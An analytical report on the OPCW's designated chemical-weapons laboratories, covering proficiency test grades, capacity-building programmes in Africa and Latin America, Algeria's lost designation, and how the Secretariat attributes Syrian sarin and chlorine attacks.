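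Chemical G is an amidine, a type of compound that forms one part of a novichok molecule. Of the 23 participants that submitted a report, seven found it, and only those seven received an A. Two were Russian, and the others were from China, India, Pakistan, Poland and Sweden. Laboratories from Belgium, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Algeria missed only G and received a B. The results suggest that the non-Western laboratories are technically capable, although several strong Western laboratories did not take this test.

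The results for chemical B are more worrying. It forms when water breaks down A-234, the novichok that Lavrov acknowledged was in the Salisbury samples. Ten of the 23 laboratories did not report it, six years after the Salisbury attack. Eight of the ten were not designated, so the OPCW would not have sent them real samples. The other two were the Romanian laboratory and the Indian one that now appear to be suspended, which is some evidence that the system removes the right laboratories.

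In the 57th test, only two of the 17 regular participants, from Australia and Türkiye, received an A (OPCW, 2025). Another amidine was the main obstacle, and at least 11 of the 16 participants that reported on time missed it. The test also included the two ingredients of BZ, the drug at the centre of the Salisbury dispute. The 58th test had no amidine, and most of its chemicals were relatives of mustard gas. Twelve of the 25 regular participants received an A, according to OPCW.

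The jump from four A's to fourteen overstates how much the network improved in a few months. Designated laboratories need to take only one test a year, and more of the strong ones chose the 58th. That test was probably also easier. Of the nine laboratories rated in all three tests, eight did better in the 58th than in the 56th, and practice is unlikely to explain all of that improvement.

The type of mistake also changed between the 56th and 58th tests. In the 56th, laboratories lost 53 marks, 32 of them for chemicals they did not report. In the 58th, they lost 28, only five of them for unreported chemicals. They lost the other 23 for chemicals they had identified correctly but could not prove to the examiners' satisfaction. Chemists at these laboratories could already assess a finding for their government, though they could not yet produce their own.

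### Credit for real samples

A designated laboratory can also earn an A without taking a test. In December 2015 the Conference accepted that compulsory tests were "a significant burden" on laboratories already analysing real samples for the OPCW. Since 2016, decision C-20/DEC.4 has allowed the Secretariat to credit such a laboratory with an A in the next test if it concludes that the laboratory identified the chemicals in the control samples, that its analysis and report met the test standard, and that the job took at least as much work as a test.

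These credits are one of the few public traces of which laboratories analyse real samples. The March 2026 table marks 16 ratings with a small "1". According to a footnote in the 2021 and 2024 editions, the mark means an A under C-20/DEC.4 for a laboratory that did not take the test. If the mark still means that, laboratories in 12 states analysed real samples for the OPCW in or shortly before the period from 2023 to 2025: Belgium, Brazil, China, Finland, France, Germany, Iran, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States. The table does not link any of these laboratories to a case. A missing credit does not prove that a laboratory received no samples, because the job may have been too small to count or the laboratory may have taken the test anyway.

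The March 2021 table, covering tests from 2018 to 2020, also contains 16 credits. They went to only eight states, all European or Asian: Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. China's first credit in the three editions is for a 2023 test, Iran's for a 2024 test and Brazil's for a 2025 test. The Secretariat therefore seems to have spread the work more widely. Governments that think of the OPCW's chemistry as a Western product should take this into account.

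Neither Britain nor Russia is credited in any of the three tables, though both Russian laboratories received A's in all of the last five tests they are shown as taking. The Secretariat may be avoiding laboratories whose governments are parties to its most bitter disputes, which would be sensible.

The credit favours laboratories already in use to some extent. Six laboratories received one in place of the 56th test, in which eight of the 15 designated laboratories that took part as regular participants scored below an A. In the March 2026 table, one laboratory each in Belgium, Germany, South Korea and the United States had both a credit and a B among its last three ratings. A second B in place of the credit would have left each of them below the standard. A suspended laboratory cannot get the credit because it receives no real samples, so it has to recover through the tests.

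In 2021 the Belgian and Swiss laboratories met the standard on credits alone, without a rating from taking any of the six tests in the table. Their later ratings suggest that their skills had not slipped. The Swiss laboratory's next ratings as a test participant were a B and then an A, and the Belgian laboratory's were two A's. New laboratories can also benefit from credits, as Brazil's laboratory and South Korea's second one have.

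A more serious objection is that credits are harder to scrutinize than test results. When a laboratory takes a test, a national laboratory from another country helps mark it, and anyone can see which chemicals the laboratory missed. A credit depends on the Secretariat's own assessment of a laboratory whose findings it may be about to use, and the OPCW publishes only the resulting A grade. It could also publish how many chemicals were in the control samples and how many the laboratory found, without revealing anything about the case.

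### Samples from the human body

Laboratories that analyse blood, urine and tissue have had a separate designation since 2016. This work needs more sensitive instruments and staff who know how to handle biological material. Under OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024), a laboratory needs accreditation and either two A's or an A and a B in the last two biomedical tests. One C or D, two B's in a row, or an F for anything other than a false positive leads to suspension. A designated laboratory must take part in the annual test unless it has a credit for real samples.

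The biomedical scheme is stricter about attendance, because a laboratory on the environmental list can choose between two tests a year. Its standard for ratings is arguably looser. The 2025 biomedical test had four chemicals, so two tests of that size would allow one failure in eight chemicals, compared with one in about 21 for environmental samples. On the same assumptions as before, a laboratory that succeeds with 95% of chemicals would meet the biomedical standard 94% of the time.

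Laboratories did very well in the 2025 biomedical test. The samples contained two novichoks, A-230 and A-232, and the acids they break down into. OPCW (2025) gave 22 of the 24 regular participants an A and one a B. The remaining laboratory missed all four chemicals and reported two that were not in the samples. In the 56th environmental test, ten laboratories had missed a very similar acid. The biomedical results were probably better largely because of who took part, since 16 of the 24 laboratories were already on the designated list. Some laboratories may also have learned what to look for, as Romania's missed the acid in the environmental test but found all four chemicals in the biomedical one.

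Even fewer countries have designated laboratories for biomedical samples, such as the Salisbury blood samples, than for environmental ones. In August 2024 there were 18 biomedical laboratories in 14 states, and one, almost certainly India's, was suspended after receiving a C. Five years earlier, OPCW (2019) listed 17 in 12 states. All 14 states also had a laboratory on the environmental list of March 2026, so the biomedical network added no countries. The Czech Republic and Hungary could change that. Neither was on either list, but a military medical laboratory in each received an A in 2025.

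### Which states have a laboratory

In March 2026 the environmental list had 29 laboratories in 24 states. The table groups them by the regional groups the OPCW uses for Council seats, with Türkiye in the Western group, and also lists the biomedical laboratories as of August 2024. The suspensions shown are inferred from the ratings.

| Regional group | Environmental laboratories | States with one | Probably suspended | Biomedical laboratories |
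|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and other states | 14 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| Asia | 10 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the suspended laboratories, the Director-General could choose from 25 laboratories in 21 states. The two remaining in the Eastern European group are both Russian, so every other country in that group depends on laboratories in Russia or in another region. Africa, which has nine seats on the Council, has no laboratory on either list.

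The network has grown since OPCW (2019) counted 22 laboratories, but it has recently lost some of that ground.

| Date of list | Laboratories | States | Suspended | Available for real samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 22 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| March 2021 | 23 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| August 2024 | 30 | 25 | 1 | 29 |
| March 2026 | 29 | 24 | 4 | 25 |

Most of the recent losses were among the newer laboratories. Seven laboratories joined, or perhaps in some cases rejoined, the list between March 2021 and August 2024: those of Algeria, Brazil, Japan, Poland and Türkiye, and second laboratories in India and South Korea. By March 2026, only the Brazilian, Turkish and second South Korean laboratories were still in good standing, compared with 22 of the 23 already on the list in 2021. Seven is a small number, and the two tests with amidines were difficult for all participants, but a government planning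 a laboratory should budget for staying on the list as well as joining it.

Of the 24 states with a designated laboratory, 18 were high-income in the World Bank's July 2025 classification, compared with only about a third of all OPCW members. Brazil, China, Iran and Türkiye were upper-middle-income, and India and Pakistan were lower-middle-income. These six states had eight of the 29 laboratories. No low-income country had one.

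Wealth alone does not get a country onto the list, however. Denmark's emergency management laboratory scored on none of the eight chemicals in the 56th test, and the laboratory of Italy's customs agency received a D in the 57th and a C in the 58th. Neither country is on the list. Pakistan is far poorer than both, but its laboratory received an A in each of the last five tests shown for it. The six middle-income states on the list all have large armed forces, and military priorities probably explain their presence better than income does.

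The owners of the laboratories point the same way. Judging by their names and parent bodies, at least 22 of the 29 belong to armed forces, defence ministries or defence research agencies. That is unsurprising, because defence laboratories already work with small amounts of warfare agents to test masks and detectors. Four more are harder to classify:

- TNO in the Netherlands is an independent research organisation, but the designated unit does defence work.
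- The Swiss laboratory at Spiez is part of the civil protection office, which sits within the defence ministry.
- Lawrence Livermore belongs to the US Department of Energy and designs nuclear weapons.
- Russia's second laboratory is part of a state enterprise that analyses chemical weapons for destruction.

Only three designated laboratories are plainly civilian: those of the University of Helsinki in Finland, the Turkish health ministry, and the Indian Institute of Chemical Technology. The Indian one is probably suspended, which would leave a government that trusted only civilian chemists with two laboratories, the minimum the Convention requires to analyse a single sample.

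## Efforts to qualify laboratories in Africa and Latin America

In 2019 the OPCW began a British-funded project to help laboratories in Africa and Latin America qualify for designation. Germany, Spain and the European Union have paid for similar work. The results so far are modest. Algeria's laboratory won designation in April 2024 but had lost it by March 2026, which left Africa with none. Brazil's army laboratory is still the only designated laboratory in Latin America. Laboratories in Nigeria, South Africa and Morocco, and a second one in Brazil, could now qualify with two or three more good tests.

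### What the programmes offer

The British-funded project mainly gives laboratories practice for the proficiency test. VERIFIN, the designated laboratory at the University of Helsinki, trains the African participants. Spain's National Institute of Aerospace Technology (INTA), which runs the Spanish designated laboratory, trains the Latin American ones. In early 2022, VERIFIN gave each laboratory samples to analyse, coached each one separately, and then held joint sessions to compare experiences. Thirteen people from Nigeria and Kenya took part over two months (OPCW, 2022).

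The project runs in phases of about a year. The sixth ended in March 2025 and helped one laboratory each in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, according to the OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025), a report on the Convention's article about cooperation in peaceful chemistry. The Finnish and Spanish trainers sent out samples, evaluated the results and discussed problems in online workshops. Two Spanish experts and a Secretariat official also visited the Brazilian and Chilean laboratories to teach staff on their own instruments. Two Kenyans and two Nigerians spent a week in Helsinki, and chemists from Brazil and Chile went to Madrid. Six people from Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria went to the OPCW's centre in the Netherlands to practise for the test.

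The numbers were larger in earlier phases. OPCW (2021) reported that 29 chemists from the same four countries attended the Finnish and Spanish courses in March 2021, and OPCW (2023) reported that the fourth phase helped six laboratories. The OPCW does not give the project's cost in any of these notices, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost per laboratory.

Spain pays for a five-year project that helps less experienced laboratories in Spanish-speaking countries prepare for the Convention Chemical Analysis Competency Test, an entry-level alternative to the proficiency test. In March 2025, INTA's laboratory ran a week of practice analyses for five of these laboratories, two in Peru and one each in Argentina, Guatemala and Uruguay.

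Twinning pairs a laboratory with a more advanced one, preferably one that is already designated. It usually lasts longer than a course and is tailored to one laboratory's weaknesses. The American laboratory at Lawrence Livermore, for example, is helping Morocco's police laboratory. That project began with a two-day visit in November 2024 to check the information the Moroccans had supplied, settle the plan and identify what they lacked. The Dutch laboratory TNO is helping South Africa's Protechnik, a division of the state arms company Armscor, through online consultations and on-site training. The European Union pays part of the programme's costs.

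There are also short courses on particular problems. In September 2024 VERIFIN taught a course on laboratory management for the accreditation that designation requires. In December seven people from seven African countries went to Wrocław, Poland, to learn basic maintenance and repair of laboratory instruments. In the year to August 2025 the OPCW held 17 laboratory courses for 209 people from 58 states.

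The OPCW judges these programmes by feedback from participants and governments and by following participants' careers. These methods can show whether people found a course useful, but not whether their laboratory can identify an unknown chemical in 15 days. In 2023 the OPCW said that five of the six laboratories in the British-funded project had taken its tests and improved, but it gave no scores. The published results of the 56th, 57th and 58th proficiency tests are much better evidence of the laboratories' ability.

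### Algeria's designation and its loss

Algeria's laboratory belongs to the National Gendarmerie, a military police force, and normally does forensic work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Algeria*, an American programme had mentored the laboratory, which held accreditation in twelve forensic disciplines, including toxicology. Both probably came several years before it qualified with the OPCW, because the notice cites the 2005 edition of the accreditation standard, which a 2017 edition has replaced.

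In 2021 the laboratory received a D in a proficiency test. OPCW ratings show that it took the next test, in 2022, as an unrated trial participant and then received a B and two A's. The OPCW designated it on 4 April 2024. The OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) describes it as the first African laboratory to be designated since 2006 but does not name the earlier one. That laboratory was probably South African, since a South African laboratory was one of the three that analysed samples in the 2003 rehearsal.

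The OPCW describes Algeria's designation as the key outcome of its twinning with the German armed forces' laboratory, but the dates suggest a smaller German contribution. Diplomat Magazine's *Algeria strengthens its cooperation with Germany under the banner of OPCW* reports that the two sides signed the agreements in May 2023, when the Algerians had already improved from a D to a B. Unless the Germans had helped informally before then, their help can explain only the last part of the improvement.

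The agreements provided for a 41-month project, but the last training took place in January 2025, 20 months after the signing. In the 56th test, which was then under way, the Algerian laboratory and its German mentor both missed the same chemical out of eight, and each received a B.

The 57th test was the first to begin after the mentoring ended. The Algerians found and documented six of the seven chemicals, and only the Australian and Turkish laboratories documented more. But the Algerians also reported 2-(N,N-diethylamino)ethanesulfonic acid, which the OPCW classified as a false positive, so they received an F. The compound can form when a nerve agent related to VX breaks down. In a real case, this mistake could have led investigators to suspect a nerve agent that nobody had used, which explains why the OPCW penalizes false positives so harshly.

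Without the false positive, the laboratory would have received a B. Its last three ratings would then have been an A and two B's, which is one B more than allowed, but the usual penalty for that seems to be suspension. The false positive is probably why the laboratory lost its designation instead of being suspended.

The OPCW published the F on 13 August 2025. In its report of 1 September, it still called the twinning project a success and did not mention the result. Algeria's delegation did not mention it either in its November address to the member states (Algerian Delegation to the OPCW, *Statement by the Algerian Delegation*, 2025). By 23 March 2026, the laboratory had disappeared from the OPCW list without explanation. It had been designated for 16 to 24 months.

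Algeria cannot have regained it since, because its laboratory did not take the 58th test and needs three good ratings in a row to replace the F. If the laboratory took every test from the 59th onwards and the OPCW kept to its usual calendar, the third result would arrive in about August 2027.

### Results elsewhere in Africa

The table shows how many chemicals each African laboratory identified with sufficient data. "Unrated" means the laboratory was a trial participant, which receives the same kind of feedback but no rating.

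| Laboratory | Main outside help | 56th test | 57th test | 58th test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, gendarmerie | Germany | 7 of 8 (B) | 6 of 7 (F) | did not take part |
| Nigeria, food and drug agency | Finland, with British funding | 1 of 8 (D) | 5 of 7 (C) | 6 of 7 (B) |
| South Africa, Protechnik | Netherlands | 5 of 8 (C) | withdrew | 6 of 7 (B) |
| Morocco, gendarmerie | Brazil (planned) | did not take part | 4 of 7 (C) | 5 of 7 (C) |
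| Morocco, police | United States | did not take part | did not take part | 7 of 7 (unrated) |
| Kenya, government chemist | Finland, with British funding | did not take part | did not take part | 3 of 7 (unrated) |
| Tanzania, government chemist | general courses | did not take part | did not take part | 0 of 7 (unrated) |

The OPCW does not name the Nigerian and Kenyan laboratories in the British-funded project, but they are presumably the two shown here.

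Nigeria's improvement is the most striking, and it came mainly from better documentation of the chemicals its chemists found. OPCW results show that in the 56th test they reported six of the eight chemicals but had good enough data to prove only one. In the 57th they reported six of seven and proved five, and in the 58th they reported all seven and proved six.

The British-funded training may well have helped. The Nigerians went to Helsinki in February 2025 and to the OPCW's centre in March, just before the 57th test began. But they had attended a course that covered reporting in March 2024, according to OPCW (2024), and still received a D afterwards for poorly documented findings. Laboratories can also make similar progress without the project. One of Türkiye's, at the research institute TÜBİTAK, likewise went from one chemical out of eight in the 56th test to six out of seven in the 58th.

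South Africa's Protechnik and the Brazilian navy's laboratory got the same score as Nigeria in the 58th test. OPCW results show that all three lost only one mark, for the same chemical, a relative of mustard gas with a ring structure, which they found but could not prove was present. Each would have received an A if it had documented that chemical adequately.

Designation is further off than that suggests. Each of the three laboratories has a C among its earlier ratings, so the B in the 58th test is the first rating that can count towards the standard of two A's and a B. To qualify as quickly as possible, each would need an A in both of the next two tests. Each test has seven chemicals, so the laboratory would have to succeed with 14 in a row. If it succeeds with each chemical with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of doing so is q¹⁴, which is 87% when q is 99%, 49% when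 q is 95%, and 23% when q is 90%. The second of those tests should end in about March 2027. No other African laboratory could have qualified sooner, so the continent still has no designated laboratory in December 2026.

If Nigeria's laboratory qualified, it would be one of the network's few civilian ones, since it belongs to a food and drug regulator.

Morocco has two laboratories seeking designation. In the 58th proficiency test, the gendarmerie's laboratory found all seven chemicals but could prove the presence of only five. The police laboratory proved all seven, a year after the first visit from its American twinning partners. The test was easier for the police laboratory in one respect, because as a trial participant it risked nothing by reporting a doubtful chemical, but it reported none incorrectly. On this result, it may be the best laboratory in Africa for chemical weapons analysis.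 It still needs three good ratings to be designated, which would take until about August 2027.

Kenya and Tanzania are much further from designation. The Kenyan chemists reported only four of the seven chemicals but proved three of them, while the Tanzanians reported six and proved none. Kenya had been in the British-funded project for at least five years by then, and in 2024 the OPCW had credited both its laboratory and Nigeria's with "significant progress". The training might explain the Kenyans' better documentation, but they still missed three chemicals. The same project, with the same Finnish trainers, coincided with a large improvement in Nigeria, while Kenya remained far from designation.

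The OPCW said in March 2024 that the British-funded project's goal was to establish a designated laboratory in Africa. About two weeks later, a laboratory in Algeria was designated, but Germany had helped it under a separate programme. No African laboratory in the British-funded project has qualified since the project began.

### Brazil and Chile

The Brazilian army's laboratory must have qualified between March 2021, when it was not on the list, and May 2023, when the OPCW called Africa the only region without a designated laboratory. It did not take the 50th test, in 2021, or the 51st, in 2022. Because a laboratory must have taken three of the last five tests, at least two of its qualifying results must come from mid-2021 or earlier. It is unclear whether the British-funded project helped, because the OPCW did not name the participating Brazilian laboratories in its notices on the project's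 early phases.

The army laboratory has since kept its designation with one grade a year, the minimum. It earned A's as an ordinary participant in 2022 and 2023, then an A for marking the 56th test and another in 2025, apparently as credit for analysing real samples. As a result, nobody outside the OPCW has seen its score on an ordinary test since 2023.

The Brazilian navy's laboratory, which the British-funded project supports, has had more difficulty. It identified six of eight chemicals in the 56th test, four of seven in the 57th and six of seven in the 58th, earning two C's and a B. Its qualification would help the region, because Latin America now has only one designated laboratory and Algeria's experience shows that one bad test can leave a region without any.

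The Chilean laboratory belongs to the Investigations Police. Its chemists have attended the project's courses since at least 2021, and trainers visited in February 2025, but the laboratory took none of the three proficiency tests. It may have taken the entry-level test, but the OPCW did not give scores for that test when it described the project, so there is hardly any public evidence of the laboratory's ability.

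### The costs of qualifying and staying qualified

A laboratory that makes no mistakes needs three tests to qualify, which takes about 18 months at two tests a year. Algeria's laboratory was designated between two and three years after it received a D grade on a test. Türkiye's health ministry laboratory took seven years from its first test. Meanwhile, a laboratory has to pay for its accreditation, its instruments and its chemists' time, including time spent on a follow-up report after any mistake.

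Qualifying a laboratory is probably not the best use of scarce money and staff for many governments. According to the OPCW, 27 African member states in 2025 had only partial legislation to carry out the Convention or had reported none. Without such legislation, a government may struggle to prosecute someone for making a nerve agent, however good its laboratory is. Drafting a law is also much cheaper than qualifying a laboratory.

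The most obvious objection to the present approach is that it depends on donors. The British-funded project's phases are shorter than the 18 months a laboratory needs to qualify even if it performs perfectly, so a laboratory cannot be sure at the start that the help will last until it qualifies. Algeria's case suggests that laboratories may also need help after designation, although a single false positive cannot be confidently attributed to the end of the mentoring.

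The donors are also mostly Western, and a government that distrusts them might suspect that a laboratory trained with their money would share their outlook as well as their methods. This worry is easy to exaggerate, because the chemists learn to identify compounds that somebody else has hidden in a sample, and everyone is marked the same way. Some of the teachers are also from outside the West. An Indian institute taught 20 chemists from 20 countries in Hyderabad in September 2024, and China provided staff for a course for customs laboratories that November.

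Recipients say publicly that they want more of this help. In November 2025, Algeria's delegation thanked the partners for their support and said it expected more projects in the next phase of the OPCW's Africa programme. Diplomats rarely criticise donors in front of them, so this is weak evidence that dependence causes no problems. The OPCW says that its regular budget pays for the programme's activities and that donations expand them. It also consulted African governments about their needs before designing the 2026 to 2028 phase, an approach Algeria praised.

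Maintaining instruments is a more practical problem. If the main instrument fails during the 15 days of a test, the laboratory may lose the whole test and months of progress. The maintenance course in Wrocław was a sensible response, but it had only seven participants and taught basic work. The OPCW planned a second course for African states in Algiers in December 2025. A technician who can clean and adjust an instrument still needs spare parts, and sometimes the manufacturer's engineer. The OPCW also has a programme to transfer used equipment between countries, but it relies mainly on donations. In the year to August 2025, the OPCW reported contacts with possible donors but no transfers.

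Laboratories may also lose the people they have trained. It is unclear how often this happens, but the groups are so small that one departure could matter. Kenya and Nigeria each sent two chemists to Helsinki in 2025, so if one resigned, the laboratory would lose half of that year's Finnish training. Chemists could also leave for the OPCW itself. One stated aim of its analytical chemistry courses is to give national authorities and the Secretariat more people to draw on, and it notes with approval that several graduates of another programme, for chemists and engineers in industry, later joined its staff. Such hiring benefits the Secretariat and probably the graduates, but not necessarily the laboratories they leave.

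Visits by trainers reduce this risk because more of the staff can take part, while fellowships abroad increase it. In July 2025 the OPCW announced a fellowship for African chemists to work on toxins from living organisms at its centre in the Netherlands. A catalogue entry in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank shows that it invited applications for another in October 2026. The fellows should gain experience they could not get at home, but their laboratories will benefit only if they return.

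### Whether one laboratory helps its neighbours

Governments with a designated laboratory in their region still could not use it to check the OPCW's findings in most disputes, because they would have no sample to send.

The benefit comes mostly from teaching, which does not require designation. In July 2021, the year it received a D in a proficiency test, the Algerian laboratory helped to run an online course on detecting, sampling and identifying toxic chemicals for experts from across Africa, according to OPCW (2021). In February 2025, while it was designated, it helped to teach a course in Algiers on taking samples in heavily contaminated places. It was also due to run a maintenance course with the Secretariat in December 2025, after it had received an F. Neighbouring countries therefore lost less than the laboratory's removal from the list of designated laboratories suggests.

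Brazil's army laboratory could become a similar resource for Latin America and beyond. With German funding, the OPCW has been arranging for it to mentor the Moroccan gendarmerie's laboratory, although the two had not completed their agreement in September 2025. Algeria's laboratory is much closer to Morocco, but Algeria broke off diplomatic relations with Morocco in 2021, and a shared regional laboratory is of little use to a government that does not trust the country that owns it.

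For most African states, training the people who collect evidence may be more useful than having a laboratory nearby. Between October 2024 and April 2025, with French funding, the Secretariat taught police from French-speaking African countries to manage the site of a chemical incident, preserve samples and maintain a chain of custody. Part of the course took place at a counter-terrorism academy in Côte d'Ivoire. An officer who has kept a custody record knows where gaps are likely and can look for them in an OPCW report without needing a laboratory.

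## How the Secretariat identifies who used a chemical weapon

To name perpetrators in Syria, the Secretariat has combined laboratory results with munitions analysis, flight data, witness accounts and information from governments. Even a state with a designated laboratory can therefore check only part of such a finding.

### From the Fact-Finding Mission to the 2018 decision

The Fact-Finding Mission, a Secretariat team, determines whether someone used, or probably used, a chemical weapon in Syria, but not who used it. In 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran, to identify perpetrators. It assigned responsibility for six attacks, the last of which was the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Its mandate lapsed later that year after Russia vetoed a renewal.

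On 27 June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties voted to have the Secretariat identify who used chemical weapons in Syria. Its decision, C-SS-4/DEC.3, covers attacks there that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed or considers likely, if the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism issued no report on them. The Secretariat must send its findings to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and must preserve evidence for a UN body that prepares criminal cases on Syria. Elsewhere, the Director-General can help identify perpetrators only if a member state is investigating an attack on its own territory and asks for help, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

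The Secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. By then, the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 39 incidents, and the joint body had dealt with six of them. The team chose nine of the other 33 to start with (OPCW, 2020), favouring severe attacks with plenty of apparently reliable evidence. That was sensible for a small team, but a count of its findings therefore does not show how many of the war's chemical attacks each side carried out.

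### Whether the Convention allows attribution

Russia opposed the new team and warned against expanding the OPCW's competence, according to Sputnik's *OPCW Investigators Say Syrian Air Force Responsible for March 2017 Attacks* (2020). Russia argued that the Convention gives the Secretariat no power to assign blame and that this power belongs to the Security Council. Syria's government at the time refused to recognise the decision and would not give the team's coordinator a visa. The OPCW reported that some other member states also declined to help.

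The objection has some basis in the treaty text, because no article requires the Secretariat to name a perpetrator. The 2018 decision draws on the duty in Part XI to report on a weapon's origin, but whoever used a weapon may not be its source. The team also reads its mandate as covering anyone "directly or indirectly involved", including organisers and sponsors, which goes well beyond origin. If attribution required an amendment to the Convention, a single member could block it with a negative vote under Article XV.

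Supporters of the decision rely on Article VIII instead. Paragraph 19 lets the Conference decide on any matter related to the Convention that a member raises, paragraph 20 requires it to review compliance, and paragraph 37 requires the Secretariat to carry out functions the Conference delegates to it.

The Convention bans states from using chemical weapons, and the Conference cannot review a state's compliance with that ban without considering whether the state used one. It can therefore reasonably ask its staff to gather the facts, though an objector could say that it is delegating a power it does not have. The argument about the Security Council is weaker, because the UN Charter gives the Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace. Article VIII of the Convention also provides for the OPCW's Executive Council to send the UN its own conclusions in grave cases.

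The Convention's text gives less support for naming an armed group, because it is not a party and has no compliance for the Conference to review. But the Secretariat could point to the broad wording of paragraph 19 and to Article VII, which requires members to prohibit such acts by people on their territory. On the whole, the reply seems stronger than the objection, though no court has ruled on this.

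The decision divided member states, however. CBW Events, a chronicle of chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, records that supporters could pass it only by calling a vote. Attribution was then the main disagreement at that November's review conference, which failed to agree on a final report.

The team tries to stay within its powers by presenting only findings of fact. It leaves compliance to the Conference and the Council, and criminal guilt to the courts. But a finding that a state's air force dropped sarin on a town leaves hardly any legal question about whether the state broke the Convention.

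### Reasonable grounds to believe

The team names a perpetrator only if it has "reasonable grounds". It defines these as enough reliable information, consistent with other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved.

The OPCW describes this standard as consistent with those used in criminal prosecutions, but the examples it cites concern the start of a case. The International Criminal Court requires reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send a suspect to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The standard for the team's findings is therefore closer to the one for an arrest warrant than to the one for a conviction.

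A lower standard is defensible because the team cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and its findings can lead to the suspension of a state's rights but not to a prison sentence. Article VIII requires the Secretariat to tell the Council even about doubts over compliance. But the Convention does not specify how sure members must be before they punish a state, so each government has to decide whether reasonable grounds are enough.

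The team sometimes expresses more confidence than its standard requires. In its first report, on three attacks in the Syrian town of Ltamenah, it described its conclusions as "the only ones that could reasonably be reached". Criminal courts apply a similar test to circumstantial evidence. Whether the team met that test depends on how well it ruled out other explanations.

### How the team investigates

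The team starts with the Fact-Finding Mission's evidence and then collects its own. For the Ltamenah report it interviewed 20 people and received help from 16 member states. It also obtained satellite images, flight data, videos and the joint body's archives, and consulted designated laboratories, forensic institutes, munitions specialists, a toxicologist and military experts.

It then compared the evidence with four explanations:

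- someone prepared a chemical weapon elsewhere, brought it to the site and used it there;
- an aircraft dropped it;
- someone launched or spread it in another way;
- there was only a conventional attack, and someone added chemicals later to frame one side.

For each explanation, the team considered whether the people responsible had acted on orders or on their own. Syria's government had accused its opponents of staging attacks, so the team asked it for evidence. The government provided none, but the team decided not to treat its silence as a sign of guilt. Syria had refused to cooperate because it rejected the team's mandate, so this decision was fair.

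Some of the information came from people with a stake in the result. The team approached the Syria Civil Defence, or White Helmets, a rescue organisation that the Syrian government accused of staging attacks. The Syrian Network for Human Rights calls itself a primary source for all of the team's reports, and it welcomed the latest one as confirmation that the Assad government had used chemical weapons (SNHR, 2026). Such groups were often the only ones with access to the sites, so excluding them would have left little evidence. As a safeguard, the team looked for separate sources that supported each account.

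The methods have become more elaborate since then. For its fifth report, on a 2016 attack in Kafr Zeita, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and its experts simulated over 40,000 possible paths for a gas cylinder, according to OPCW (2026). The staff who worked on the report came from all five regional groups.

### The Ltamenah attacks

In March 2017 armed groups were advancing on the city of Hama and using Ltamenah, a town about 24 km away, as one of their supply centres. The team concluded that the Syrian air force attacked the town with chemical weapons three times in a week. On 24 and 30 March, at about six in the morning, a Su-22 jet dropped a sarin bomb on the town's southern outskirts, affecting at least 16 people the first time and at least 60 the second. On the afternoon of 25 March, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a cave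 hospital. The attack affected at least 30 people, and a surgeon who had been operating died.

The Fact-Finding Mission learned of these attacks while investigating Khan Shaykhun, as OPCW (2017) and the later report show. It could not visit Ltamenah, and others collected the samples. One important metal fragment from the 24 March attack did not reach the OPCW until February 2018, almost eleven months later.

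The team therefore had to reconstruct the chain of custody. It used videos whose location a specialised institute had confirmed, and interviewed people about how they had collected and stored the material. It set aside a second fragment because its origin was uncertain and the team could not fully confirm who had held it. Excluding that fragment is a good sign, but a reconstructed custody record is weaker than one that inspectors keep from the start.

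#### Comparing the sarin with Syria's stock

Sarin from different producers contains different impurities, which depend on the ingredients and the process. Together, these impurities form a chemical profile that chemists can compare with a known source. Syria declared a stock of chemical weapons when it joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW had samples of a key sarin ingredient from that stock.

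Three designated laboratories analysed five of those samples. One laboratory then made small amounts of sarin from two of them, and from an ingredient sample of its own, to see which impurities resulted. The impurity profiles strongly correlated with those found in Ltamenah and resembled the results from Khan Shaykhun.

How much such a match proves depends on how often sarin from elsewhere would produce the same profile. In terms of odds:

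odds of a Syrian source after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this profile if the source is Syrian ÷ chance of this profile if it is not)

Suppose Syrian sarin showed the profile 90% of the time. If sarin from elsewhere showed it 1% of the time, the match would multiply the odds that the sarin was Syrian by 90, so even odds would become 90 to 1. If that 1% were 30%, the match would multiply the odds by only 3. These figures are illustrative, not estimates from the case.

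The laboratory experiments mainly support the first percentage. For the second, the team relied on finding no indication that anyone other than the Syrian authorities made sarin this way. That is reasonable but harder to verify, since a government with a secret programme would not disclose its details. The full chemical analysis is in a confidential annex that every member state may read, so a government's own chemist can judge the comparison.

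The match also implies that the sarin used in 2017 came from ingredients that Syria had hidden or made later, because the OPCW had confirmed by January 2016 that all the declared weapons were destroyed. This seems less speculative now than it did in 2020. In May 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to Space War's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. These finds remove one reason to doubt that Syria still had chemical bombs, though they do not identify the ones that fell on Ltamenah.

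#### From the sarin to an air force unit

An armed group that had stolen Syrian sarin would leave the same profile as the Syrian air force, so the team needed other evidence to tell them apart.

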